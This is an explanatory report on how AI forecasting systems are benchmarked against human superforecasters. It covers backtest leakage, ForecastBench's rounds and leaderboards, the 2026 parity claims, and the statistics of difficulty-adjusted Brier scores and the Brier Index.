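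Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on Daily Oracle questions, without giving it any news. On later four-choice questions, it was right up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It can't have known about the events, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written. On questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, where random guessing would be right half the time, the same method was right only 55% and 59% of the time, respectively.

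### Early claims of human-level accuracy

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), an early backtest, paired questions from forecasting platforms with a fixed collection of dated news articles. This gave good control over the news a model was given, but today's models have training cutoffs later than many of the questions, so their training data may include the answers.

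*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, after its models' training cutoffs. Its system searched for news, made several forecasts and combined them, and was nearly as accurate as the crowd on forecasting platforms. But the system relied on date-limited search, and Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved before their deadlines, which gives away the answer, as in the question about the Queen. That share is too small to explain the whole result.

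The boldest claim came from *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* (Phan, Khoja and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. On 177 Metaculus questions, its system had a Brier score of 0.0934, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd. That difference is tiny for so few questions, and it depended on a statistical adjustment to the system's probabilities. Before the adjustment the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, whose forecasts were not adjusted in this way. Halawi tested the system on other questions and did not find the same advantage. Critics also suspected that answers had leaked through search results and that the model knew about events after its stated cutoff.

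### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), from the investment firm Bridgewater, was a more careful attempt. It describes a system in which ten AI agents research a question separately, and a supervising agent then looks for disagreements between them and runs further searches to resolve them. Because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, a formula then moves the system's probability further from 50%, so that 70% becomes about 81%.

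On 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the superforecasters' median. If the two were equally accurate, a gap this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time (p = 0.15), so the result is evidence of parity rather than an AI advantage. Without the final formula, the system scored 0.1125, which is worse than the superforecasters' median. To make the comparison fairer, Alur and colleagues also applied the formula to the superforecasters' answers, and the AI system stayed ahead even with the setting that suited the superforecasters best.

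They looked for leaks more thoroughly than earlier studies had. A language model flagged suspicious search results, and people checked a sample of 502. From this they estimated that about 1.65% of results contained information from after the forecast date. In a version of the system without the supervisor and the formula, removing everything flagged changed the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. This suggests that leaks had little effect on the score, but it is not conclusive, because the automatic check had caught only 16 of the 25 leaks that people found in the sample.

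A low leakage rate for one model also doesn't guarantee a low rate for another. On a harder set of questions from prediction markets, gpt-oss-120b seemed to be the best of the models that Alur and colleagues tried inside their system, and even beat the market price. It turned out that 17% of its news searches had leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions. Other models with the same tools had not exploited the leaks nearly as well. The complete AIA system, running on OpenAI's o3, did worse than the market on this set, with 0.1258 against 0.1106. (Alur and colleagues give two different cutoffs for o3, October 2023 and May 2024, but both are earlier than the questions.)

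The strongest check was a small live test. In August 2025, the system forecast open markets without seeing their prices, and 64 of them closed within days. On those, it scored 0.1002, against 0.1111 for the market price, a difference that could easily be luck with so few questions. Leaks can't explain the result, because the answers didn't exist yet. But the test compared the system with a market over a few days, so it doesn't directly confirm the claim about superforecasters.

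### What a strict backtest can show

Later backtests have fixed many of the flaws in earlier ones. *FutureSim* (2026) blocks web access and gives models a stored news archive to read, one simulated day at a time. Its 330 questions resolved between January and March 2026, after the training cutoffs of the models it tests.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight recent models on 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. The models could search about 20 million news pages captured before that date, and live web pages that had passed a reviewing model's check for later information. The reviewing model withheld 16% of the pages. It saw neither the question nor the answer, so it could not favour pages that supported the correct answer.

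The best model, GPT-6 Astra, achieved the equivalent of a Brier score of about 0.173. Search helped all eight models, and the stored archive alone provided about four fifths of the improvement. Since nothing in the archive dates from after 1 July, most of the benefit must have come from legitimate research. On 54 questions that had a match on the prediction market Polymarket, six of the models were close to the market price in accuracy, and the best three were slightly more accurate. Without search, all eight were less accurate than the market price.

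Most of the models came out after 1 July, so the test relies on their developers' stated cutoffs. Without search, the best model scored only about 0.202, so the models probably didn't remember many answers, though they may have remembered a few. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some questions were written when the outcomes were already visible.

Scores from a single forecast date can also depend heavily on luck, because one event can affect many questions. Suppose two parties are equally likely to win an election, and every question in a test has a two-thirds chance of "yes" if the first party wins and a one-third chance if the second does. A forecaster who honestly says 50% each time gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. One who bets on the first party and says 67% each time can expect 0.22 if it wins and 0.33 if it loses. This is worse on average but beats the honest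 forecaster half the time. With dozens of models in a test, the top one may just have guessed the election correctly. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend repeating backtests from several different dates.

A strict backtest is best for comparing models and tools at one point in time. It is harder to extend into a long series, because a set of questions can't be used on new models whose training data runs past its date. Wang and colleagues can generate a new set for a later date, but the older models then have to be retested, with knowledge that is even more out of date. Researchers also can't go back and ask superforecasters what they would have said in July 2026. They can compare models with people only if somebody recorded human forecasts at the time, as live tests such as ForecastBench do.

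## ForecastBench: live questions and a comparison with superforecasters

ForecastBench collects every forecast before anyone can know the answer, so it avoids the leaks that spoil many backtests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it is also the only AI forecasting benchmark that includes superforecasters. But they took part only once, in July 2024, while AI systems can enter a new round every two weeks. The institute announced likely parity in 2026, but that conclusion depends on whether two-year-old human forecasts can still be fairly compared with new AI ones.

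### How a round works

Each day at midnight UTC, a program updates a bank of possible questions from nine sources. It adds new questions, removes resolved ones and records the latest prices and statistics. In the original design by Karger and colleagues, a small language model also sorted the questions by topic and filtered out poor ones.

Four of the sources are prediction markets and forecasting platforms: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The program picks their busier questions, which tend to be better. The other five supply data series on subjects such as the economy, share prices and sports records. In 2024 the bank held 6,435 questions, half from ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests. Karger and colleagues had the program take equal numbers from each source, because a simple random draw would have made ForecastBench largely a test of predicting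 unrest.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, give the timetable for each round. For the round of 10 May 2026, it works out like this:

- **30 April:** The program draws 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions from the bank. It also records the shown price for each market question.
- **10 May:** The institute publishes the questions at midnight UTC, and teams have until the end of the day to submit their forecasts.
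- **11 May:** The institute publishes the forecasts, so anyone can check them against the outcomes later.
- **Late May:** The first results come in.
- **29 June:** After 50 days, the new entries appear on the main leaderboard.

The ten days at the start give the institute time to survey people when it wants human forecasts on the same questions. The 50-day wait is needed because rankings based on fewer results are unreliable, though some instability remains even then. *The copier line* cites the institute's analysis of market questions, in which the top quarter of the ranking kept only about 70% of its members.

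The wait also limits what a new entry's score can measure. The first three forecast dates for a dataset question are 7, 30 and 90 days away, so only the first two have passed by day 50. A newly listed system's score therefore covers only dataset forecasts up to 30 days ahead and market questions that have resolved by then.

### Three leaderboards

The parity announcement was based on the Tournament leaderboard, which allows any tools, extra training or combination of models. Bastani and colleagues give Tournament entries a recent market price with each market question. The Baseline leaderboard allows none of these additions, and its models get no market prices. That makes it the better guide to progress in the models themselves, but *The copier line* reports that the institute plans to retire it.

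A third, preliminary leaderboard gives early results for entries that are still in their 50-day wait. It covers only dataset questions, and an entry appears once at least 225 of them have resolved, usually about ten days after submission. Only the seven-day forecasts can have resolved by then, so the first preliminary rankings show how well systems predict data series a week ahead.

In March 2026, four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters' median on the preliminary leaderboard, and some commentators announced that AI had caught up. Good Judgment noted that by mid-April, as more questions resolved, three of the four had fallen back below the median. In July, the institute said its analysis suggests that early results are robust. Both statements could be true, because the overall ranking can be fairly stable while entries near the superforecasters' median keep crossing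 it.

### The human panels of July 2024

For the human comparison, Karger and colleagues chose 200 of the 1,000 questions given to models in July 2024. The 500 members of the public each had an hour to answer 20 questions, and every question received at least 40 answers.

The 39 superforecasters had nine days to make their forecasts. Each began by forecasting 20 randomly chosen questions individually. In the group stage that followed, they could discuss the questions and answer more than their original 20. Questions received eight forecasts on average, though some received only three. That makes about 1,600 forecasts in all, or 41 questions per person, and most dataset questions asked for probabilities at several dates.

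The researchers scored the median answer of each panel:

| | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

The overall score is the average of the other two columns, so each type of question counts for half. The superforecasters' lead over the public and Claude was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Still, Claude's forecast was closer to the outcome than the superforecasters' about 31% of the time.

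The public and Claude scored almost the same overall, but in 2024 Claude was already better than the public on dataset questions and worse on market questions, even though its prompt included the market price. The best overall score for a model without that price was 0.136. Giving Claude recent news articles as well as the price did not help, and it scored 0.127 with both.

### The scores since 2024

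The 2024 results are easy to interpret because people and models answered the same questions. Later models have answered new questions, so the institute switched to difficulty-adjusted Brier scores.

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues put the superforecasters at 0.081 on this scale and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 0.101. One way to understand the gap is to start from 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. The superforecasters had covered 68% of the distance from there to a perfect score of zero, and GPT-4.5 had covered 60%. The gap was also smaller than the 0.03 points separating GPT-4.5 from GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about two years earlier. (GPT-4.5 owed much of its success on market questions to copying the prices in its prompt.)

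By then the public's median had dropped from second place to 22nd. The drop in rank exaggerates the change, because the public had been ahead of the best model by only 0.001 in 2024. The same model can also appear on the leaderboard several times with different prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took four of the top ten places in 2024. A modest improvement in the models was therefore enough to move many entries past the public at once.

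The institute opened the Tournament leaderboard to outside teams that autumn. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) reported that two of these teams had tied for second place, 0.017 points behind the superforecasters. xAI gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model web search and a programming tool, had it make eight forecasts and averaged them. Cassi, a forecasting company, used a more elaborate system that breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning before settling on a probability. For market questions, the system also reconsiders any forecast far from the market price.

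The published scores look like a single series, but they are not:

| Published | Superforecasters | Best AI entry | What the numbers are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.096 | 0.122 | Brier score on the same questions |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 | Difficulty-adjusted Brier score |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 | Difficulty-adjusted Brier score |
| March 2026 | 70.6 | 67.9 | The same results on the Brier Index (higher is better) |
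| April 2026 | 80.3 | 75.8 | Brier Index, market questions only |
| August 2026 | 75.6 | 76.6 | Brier Index, market questions only |

Each row is a fair comparison as far as the adjustment works, but comparing scores down a column is misleading. The superforecasters' score went from 0.096 to 0.081 and then to 0.086, although they made no new forecasts. The best AI score appears to get slightly worse between October 2025 and March 2026. Both changes are possible because the institute recalculates the adjusted scores as more questions resolve.

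Comparing two scores from the same publication is safer. In January 2026, Bastani and colleagues reported an adjusted score of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, and 0.102 for Grok 4.20, run a year later. This was real progress on ForecastBench, but some of it may have come from Grok's search tools and averaging rather than from a better model.

Each row also shows whether people or AI did better, because converting scores to the Brier Index never changes a ranking. In April the superforecasters were well ahead on market questions, but by August Cassi's system was slightly ahead of them.

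### The parity announcement

In early July 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, judged the best human and AI forecasters too close to tell apart. One piece of evidence was a Metaculus tournament that spring in which people took the first two places and an AI system came third. The Forecasting Research Institute responded on 16 July with its own figures.

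The institute tested whether the leading systems' overall scores differed from the superforecasters' by more than chance would explain. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, and all four were above that.

The institute also reported that AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and that by July, 17 entries ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard. The top three entries were from Torchcast, another forecasting company. Cassi's system had become the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute considered this more significant because market questions often call for judgement.

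*The copier line* dates that crossing to 29 June and gives the entry's label as Cassi-2026-05-10. This matches the timetable above, under which an entry from the 10 May round became eligible for the leaderboard on 29 June. By the announcement, the entry had at most 67 days of results, too few for any of its 90-day dataset forecasts to have resolved. The superforecasters' forecasts have been resolving since 2024, so the difficulty adjustment has to correct for a large difference in how far ahead the two sets of forecasts were made.

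A high p-value can also mean that there is too little data to detect a difference. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had resolved, yet these determined half of their overall score. Suppose they had given one of those events a 10% chance and it happened instead of not happening. Their squared error on it would rise from 0.01 to 0.81, which would worsen their average on market questions by 0.014 and their overall score by 0.007. That is a lot when the lead over the best AI in March was 0.017. (The adjustment would cancel part of the damage if the market had been surprised too.)

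The uncertainty is just as large for Cassi's first place on market questions. *The copier line* compared each forecaster with the market price at the time forecasts were due. Cassi beat the market price by 0.022 Brier points and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017, but the 95% confidence interval for each ran from below 0.006 to above 0.035, so the 0.005 difference between them is weak evidence that Cassi forecasts better.

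The institute concluded that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that they could shift as more questions resolve. It also acknowledged that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable over time.

### A baseline from 2024

Eight days later, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work to governments and companies, published a reply titled *Not So Fast*. It objects that continuously improving AI systems are being compared with a "frozen human baseline", though the institute had already conceded the basic point.

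Comparing AI models in 2026 with superforecasters' results from 2024 could mislead, because superforecasters may have improved now that they can use AI too, and the adjustment for question difficulty may be imperfect. The 2024 panel may also have been unusually lucky or unlucky, which can't be checked with only one panel. Any such luck would bias every later comparison, in favour of either the AI models or the superforecasters.

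Metaculus does not have this problem, and its Pros and top bots were almost level in Wilson's summer 2026 results (p = 0.935). Metaculus's earlier report that the Pros had won every quarterly contest "by a large margin", which Good Judgment cited in July, is therefore out of date. Metaculus uses different questions and different people, so this does not confirm the ForecastBench result, but it makes an old baseline less likely to be the full explanation for the apparent parity.

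### Teamwork and updating

Good Judgment also objects that the panel did not show superforecasters at their best. It says they worked largely alone, under time pressure and with little chance to update their forecasts. A basic Good Judgment project, by comparison, has at least 16 superforecasters per question, assigns people to challenge the group's reasoning, and updates forecasts as news comes in.

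The panel did some teamwork in a group stage in the second half of the study, which Good Judgment overlooked when it wrote in April that the participants "did not work in teams". But they had only a few days of discussion while each handling some 40 questions, unlike an established team working on a handful. Tetlock's group credited its victory in the IARPA tournament partly to teams, so a full team would probably have done better, though nobody has measured by how much on ForecastBench's questions.

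Neither superforecasters nor AI systems can revise their ForecastBench forecasts after the deadline. The benchmark therefore doesn't test updating, which clients pay superforecasters to do. An AI system that matched people on a single forecast might still react worse to the next month's news.

### Which questions count as judgement

Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions test much judgement. It calls two of the institute's own examples "dataset questions in market clothing": whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports statistics and climate records provide much of the information needed to answer them.

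The criticism is fair for those examples, but other market questions are much closer to what governments ask about. The September 2025 round included one on casualties in fighting between India and Pakistan. Another was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, which takes hardly any skill to forecast because almost everyone would give the same answer. According to *The copier line*, half of all market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Forecasters have little chance to show good judgement on such questions, whatever the subject.

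Since 2024, AI developers have also learned the templates and sources of the dataset questions and can prepare for them, whereas the superforecasters were seeing the questions for the first time. Good Judgment compares this to an open-book exam. The institute planned to update the dataset questions in autumn 2026, which should reduce this advantage for a while.

Good Judgment would prefer a continuous competition on questions chosen by public and private decision makers, with several answer formats, a range of time horizons and forecasts that people and AI systems can update. This would better test what Good Judgment sells, but it would take far more of experts' time than ForecastBench does, and questions chosen by decision makers would be harder to keep consistent from year to year.

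### Many entries and one panel

Superforecasters have attempted ForecastBench once, while AI developers have made hundreds of attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes the institute's survey asking superforecasters and others when AI would beat the human score. One respondent warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

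Suppose 100 AI entries are all slightly less accurate than the superforecasters, and each has a 3% chance of beating them by luck. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The real figure would be lower, because entries often use the same models and answer the same questions, so they tend to be lucky or unlucky together.

*The copier line* offers a rough check using market questions. Of its 527 entries, 437 were clearly less accurate than the market price before any correction for the number of tests. The other 90 might be as accurate as the price. If all 90 were exactly as accurate, about two would look significantly better through luck alone, and two did: Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. *The copier line* treats these two more leniently than the rest because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable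 for the superforecasters, but the institute singled out Cassi's system because it was at the top of the ranking, where a lucky entry would also be.

Luck could more easily explain one system's early crossing than the rise of the whole field. In July, systems from three separate companies were statistically level with the superforecasters, and the number of entries above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard had grown from one to 17. Some of those entries are closely related, such as Torchcast's three, so they are not 17 independent confirmations. Still, so many entries are unlikely to have become lucky at about the same time. The narrowing of the gap should therefore carry more weight than the date of the first crossing. To check whether an individual system was just lucky, the institute could choose it and then count only its results from later rounds.

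Another superforecaster in the survey thought that overtaking the human median would be "brutally hard" because it would require excellent calibration, knowing when not to be confident, and good results across many odd types of question. A clear and lasting lead may still be that hard to achieve, and no AI system has yet shown one on ForecastBench.

### One system against the median of a crowd

The objections so far suggest that the comparison unfairly favors AI, but a reader of the October 2025 results by Bastani and colleagues argued that it unfairly favors the superforecasters. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than its individual members, so the reader thought it would be fairer to compare one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

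The effect can be large. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half of a panel say 50% while the other half say 90%. Each forecast is off by 20 points, so its expected Brier score is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, the same as always saying 50%. The panel's median is 70%, which has an expected score of 0.21, the best possible. In practice people also make mistakes in the same direction, which a median can't remove, so the benefit is smaller.

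This objection was strongest in 2025, when the best entry was a single model with a basic prompt. The leading entries of 2026 also combine multiple forecasts. xAI's system averaged eight, the same number that superforecasters made on the average question, and Cassi's combined several models. But eight answers from one model probably share more mistakes than answers from eight people, so xAI's system may have gained less from averaging than the superforecasters did.

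An AI system that matches the median is therefore about as accurate as a group of roughly eight superforecasters after a few days and some discussion. It is probably more accurate than a typical member of that group. This comparison is useful for someone deciding whether to hire a small panel or pay for an AI forecast, but it does not show whether AI can beat the best individuals or a larger, well-organised team.

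Metaculus's results for summer 2026 show how much the choice of comparison matters. The top bots nearly matched the Pros as a team, but four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, even though with 274 bots there were far more chances for one of them to get lucky.

### The next superforecaster round

If current AI systems answer the same questions as the superforecasters in the round planned for autumn 2026, researchers will be able to compare them directly for the first time since 2024, without adjusting for question difficulty. The institute also planned to add questions that ask for a range of values rather than a yes-or-no probability. Good Judgment expects that repeating the 2024 design would "reset the clock", because the new human scores would immediately start to go out of date and the panel would face the same limits on working together and updating forecasts.

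No results from the new round had appeared by early December 2026. On 19 November, Alexander, who had recently spoken to people at the institute, still cited the July announcement as evidence that AI forecasters had caught up.

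## Comparing scores earned on different questions

Superforecasters and current AI systems have answered none of the same questions, so ForecastBench can compare them only indirectly until superforecasters answer a new round. The same was true of GPT-4.5, whose position relative to the superforecasters Bastani and colleagues described as "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

The same problem arises in research on human forecasters. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that a person's average Brier score depends partly on which events that person chose to forecast. It addresses this with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates test takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. ForecastBench uses a simpler version of the same idea.

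### How a worse forecaster can get a better score

In a hypothetical example, a panel of experts always forecasts 5 percentage points too low, and a model always forecasts 15 points too low. The panel answers questions about events with a 70% chance of happening, and the model answers later questions about events with a 90% chance.

| | True probability | Forecast | Forecaster's own error | Unavoidable error | Expected Brier score |
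|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 70% | 65% | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| Model | 90% | 75% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1125 |

The model's forecasts are three times as far from the truth as the panel's, but its Brier score is almost half the panel's. If the model had made errors of the same size on the panel's questions, it would have scored 0.2325, which is worse than the panel.

Real questions vary enough in difficulty to affect comparisons between scores. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) backtested a forecasting agent on ForecastBench questions from two dates. On the Brier Index, where higher is better, the agent scored 81.3 on 100 market questions from 26 October 2025 and 86.7 on 100 from 9 November. The agent was the same both times, so the 5.4-point difference came from the questions and from luck. By comparison, only 4.5 points separated the superforecasters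 from the best AI system on market questions in April 2026. Murphy estimates that question difficulty accounts for 62% of the variation in performance.

The best remedy is to compare two forecasters only on questions that both answered. xAI's Grok 4.20, for example, had forecast the October questions but not the November ones. Its score of 79.5 on market questions looks 4.3 points worse than the agent's 83.8, which covers both sets. On the questions they shared, the gap was 1.9 points, too small to rule out chance. This method doesn't work when two forecasters have no questions in common.

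### Dataset questions and the chain of models

For dataset questions, ForecastBench uses a statistical model with two-way fixed effects. It treats each squared error as a sum of three parts:

score = forecaster effect + question effect + error.

Each forecaster has one forecaster effect, a number that stays the same across all questions, and each question has one question effect that stays the same across all forecasters. A computer finds the values that leave the smallest errors overall. The forecaster effects give the ranking, since the question effects account for the differences in difficulty.

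The method works only if some forecasters answered questions from more than one period. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the 2026 models scored well because they were good or because the 2026 questions were easy. Both explanations would fit the data equally well. In this invented example, one older model took part in both rounds and links them:

| | Average score on 2024 questions | Average score on 2025 questions |
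|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | – |
| Linking model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| New model | – | 0.15 |

On raw scores, the new model is 0.05 behind the superforecasters. But the linking model scored 0.04 worse in 2025 than in 2024, so the method treats the 2025 questions as harder by 0.04. Subtracting that from the new model's score of 0.15 gives 0.11, only 0.01 behind the superforecasters. Comparing each of them with the linking model gives the same gap, since the superforecasters beat it by 0.03 and the new model by 0.02.

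That estimate combines two comparisons. Suppose each has a standard error, or typical random error, of 0.005. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the combined estimate is √(0.005² + 0.005²), or about 0.007. If one linking model can't cover the whole period and three are needed, the estimate combines four comparisons and its standard error grows to 0.01. A 95% confidence interval would then extend about 0.02 either way, which is more than the superforecasters' overall lead of 0.017 in March 2026.

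ForecastBench links its rounds through many models rather than one. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, by the forecasting company Vaticinus Research (2026), counted 1,256 entries by leading models over 25 rounds, or about 50 a round. Averaging over many models reduces the error from any one of them. Averaging can't remove the effect of the superforecasters' luck on the 2024 questions, and it helps less when the linking models tend to make the same mistakes.

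A second kind of error does not average out, because it always favours newer models. The method assumes that the linking model is as good in 2025 as it was in 2024, but a language model's knowledge goes out of date. If the linking model's score worsens by 0.005 for that reason, the method attributes the change to harder questions and makes every newer model look 0.005 better than it is. Over three such links, the error adds up to 0.015.

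According to *The copier line*, the institute limits this problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their knowledge cutoff. Since developers release models after the cutoff, each one can serve as a link for less than a year. Covering the two years from July 2024 to July 2026 therefore takes at least three successive models. The rule reduces the error from outdated knowledge but increases the random error by making the chain longer.

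### Market questions and the price

Every market question comes with a market forecast, so these questions don't need a chain. On the Tournament leaderboard, a market question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. ForecastBench subtracts this from the forecaster's squared error. A negative result means the forecaster did better than the market.

Suppose the market price is 80% and a forecaster says 90%. If the event happens, the forecaster's squared error is 0.01 and the market's is 0.04, so the adjusted score is −0.03. If it doesn't happen, the errors are 0.81 and 0.64, and the adjusted score is +0.17.

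The algebra shows why subtracting the market's error helps. If an event has true probability p, a forecaster says f and the market price is m, the expected squared errors are

- (f − p)² + p(1 − p) for the forecaster
- (m − p)² + p(1 − p) for the market.

Subtracting the market's score from the forecaster's cancels the unavoidable part, p(1 − p), and leaves (f − p)² − (m − p)², the forecaster's own error minus the market's. A forecaster no longer gains by answering questions about near-certain events, but can still gain by answering questions on which the market is badly wrong. The comparison between 2024 and 2026 also assumes that markets were about equally accurate in both years. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, today's AI systems are being measured against a harder benchmark than the superforecasters were.

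This adjustment takes the same amount off everyone's score, so it can't change the order of forecasters who answered the same questions. Vaticinus Research checked this within each of the 25 rounds and found identical rankings with and without subtracting the market's error. The adjustment matters only when comparing forecasters who answered different sets of questions, such as superforecasters and current AI systems.

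*The copier line* reports that the superforecasters had a raw Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions, while the market scored 0.1003. The market's average over all market questions on ForecastBench was better, at 0.0769. The superforecasters therefore had harder questions than usual, and it would have been unfair to compare their raw score with scores earned on other questions.

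The Baseline leaderboard also uses two-way fixed effects for market questions. *The copier line* reports the institute's explanation that models without tools are at a disadvantage against the latest market price, so it would be the wrong standard for them. Over five days in August 2026, all 2,987 market-question difficulties changed on the Baseline leaderboard, because every new result alters the whole fit, while none changed on the Tournament leaderboard. Dataset scores depend on the same kind of fit, so they can change even for a forecaster who has stopped forecasting.

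*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which describes another forecasting benchmark, subtracts the average score on each question instead of the market's error. This is useful for comparing systems tested together but less useful for tracking progress, because if every system improved by the same amount, the average would too, and the adjusted scores would not change.

### Testing the adjustment

One way to check a scoring method is to simulate forecasters whose true accuracy is known, give them different questions and see which method comes closest to the true ranking. *The copier line* gives the institute's results from such a test, as rank correlations with the true order:

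| Scoring method | Rank correlation with true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Absolute Brier Skill Score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

The adjustment is clearly better than using raw scores. The simulation also covered cases where the market's estimate of difficulty differed from the forecasters'. But because the forecasters were simulated, the test can't rule out problems its designers didn't think to include.

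*The copier line* tests for one such problem in the real data. The market adjustment is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market is about the same on easy and hard questions, but it wasn't. When the market's squared error was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. A forecaster could therefore look better just by getting harder questions.

Sorting the questions by price, which doesn't depend on the outcome, showed the same pattern. Relative to the market, the average forecaster did best on questions priced near 50% and worst on those priced near 0% or 100%. The difference was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market, but it was only 0.013 among the 90 strongest forecasters. Reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match the usual mix of prices changed their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179. This flaw had almost no effect on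 the human comparison, though it could matter more for weaker models or a different mix of questions.

### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, the leaderboard's main figure has been the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

ForecastBench puts the difficulty-adjusted score into this formula. Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the index because Brier scores are in squared units, which are hard to interpret. A perfect forecaster gets 100, one who always says 50% gets 50, and one who is always certain and wrong gets 0.

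The superforecasters' score of 0.086 in March converts to an index of 70.6. Someone who gave a probability of 70.6% to every event that happened, and 29.4% to every event that didn't, would have the same index. The index is not the percentage of questions the superforecasters got right. A forecaster who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that didn't would favor the correct outcome every time and still have an index of only 51.

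The square root also makes the same improvement in Brier score add more to the index when the score is already low. Going from a Brier score of 0.25 to 0.24 adds 1.0 point, while going from 0.05 to 0.04 adds 2.4 points. A steady improvement in Brier scores will therefore look like accelerating progress on the index.

Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score, but corrected this on 5 March after two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, questioned it. With a single question, the index is 100 times the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. This is the linear rule from the first section, which rewards exaggeration.

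The incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. With many independent questions, luck has little effect on the average Brier score, so the forecasts that give the best expected Brier score also give nearly the best expected index. In a calculation by Kučinskas and colleagues with ten independent questions, the forecasts with the best expected index were already very close to honest ones. ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions, though not all of them are independent.

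The correction didn't change the rankings, because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before taking the square root. Taking the square root first could have changed them. Suppose one forecaster is off by 0.1 on one question and 0.5 on another, while a second is off by 0.35 on both. Their average Brier scores are 0.13 and 0.1225, so the second forecaster ranks higher, with an index of 65 against 64. If ForecastBench calculated an index for each question and then averaged, the first forecaster would win by 70 to 65, because the penalty for the one large mistake would be too small.

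### How the superforecasters' score fell without new forecasts

In April 2026, the superforecasters had a Brier Index of 80.3 on market questions. By August it had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous post on a forecasting forum, explains the drop using the institute's public data and code.

The adjusted market score is negative for anyone who beats the market, and a negative number has no real square root, so ForecastBench adds a constant before calculating the index. *The copier line* calls this constant the anchor. It is the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, including the many that the superforecasters never saw.

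| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted market score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Anchor | about 0.056 | 0.0769 |
| Sum of the two | about 0.039 | 0.0596 |
| Square root | 0.197 | 0.244 |
| Published Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

As new questions resolved, the market's average error went up, and the anchor rose by 37%. That lowered the index of every forecaster whose adjusted score stayed the same, and it narrowed the gaps between forecasters' indexes. A forecaster exactly as accurate as the due-date price would have been 4.0 index points behind the superforecasters in April and 3.3 behind in August, even with the same gap in Brier points.

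Other documents support the calculation. The post by Kučinskas and colleagues gives the same formula for the index, and Bastani and colleagues confirm that the market's Brier score sets the difficulty of market questions. Good Judgment recorded the 80.3 in April and converted it to a Brier score of about 0.039, as in the table. The anchor comes only from *The copier line*, which derives nearly the same August value in two ways, by averaging the difficulties in the institute's data and by working backwards from the published index.

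The drift has also hidden progress by AI systems. The best AI entry's market index rose only from 75.8 in April to 76.6 in August. Without the anchor, the April figure corresponds to an adjusted score of about +0.0025, slightly worse than the market. The August leader, Cassi's system, had an adjusted score of −0.0220. If the anchor had stayed at its April level, Cassi's index would have been about 81.5. The uncertainty around Cassi's score is large, so some of that jump may be luck, but the published index could not have shown the jump whether or not it was real.

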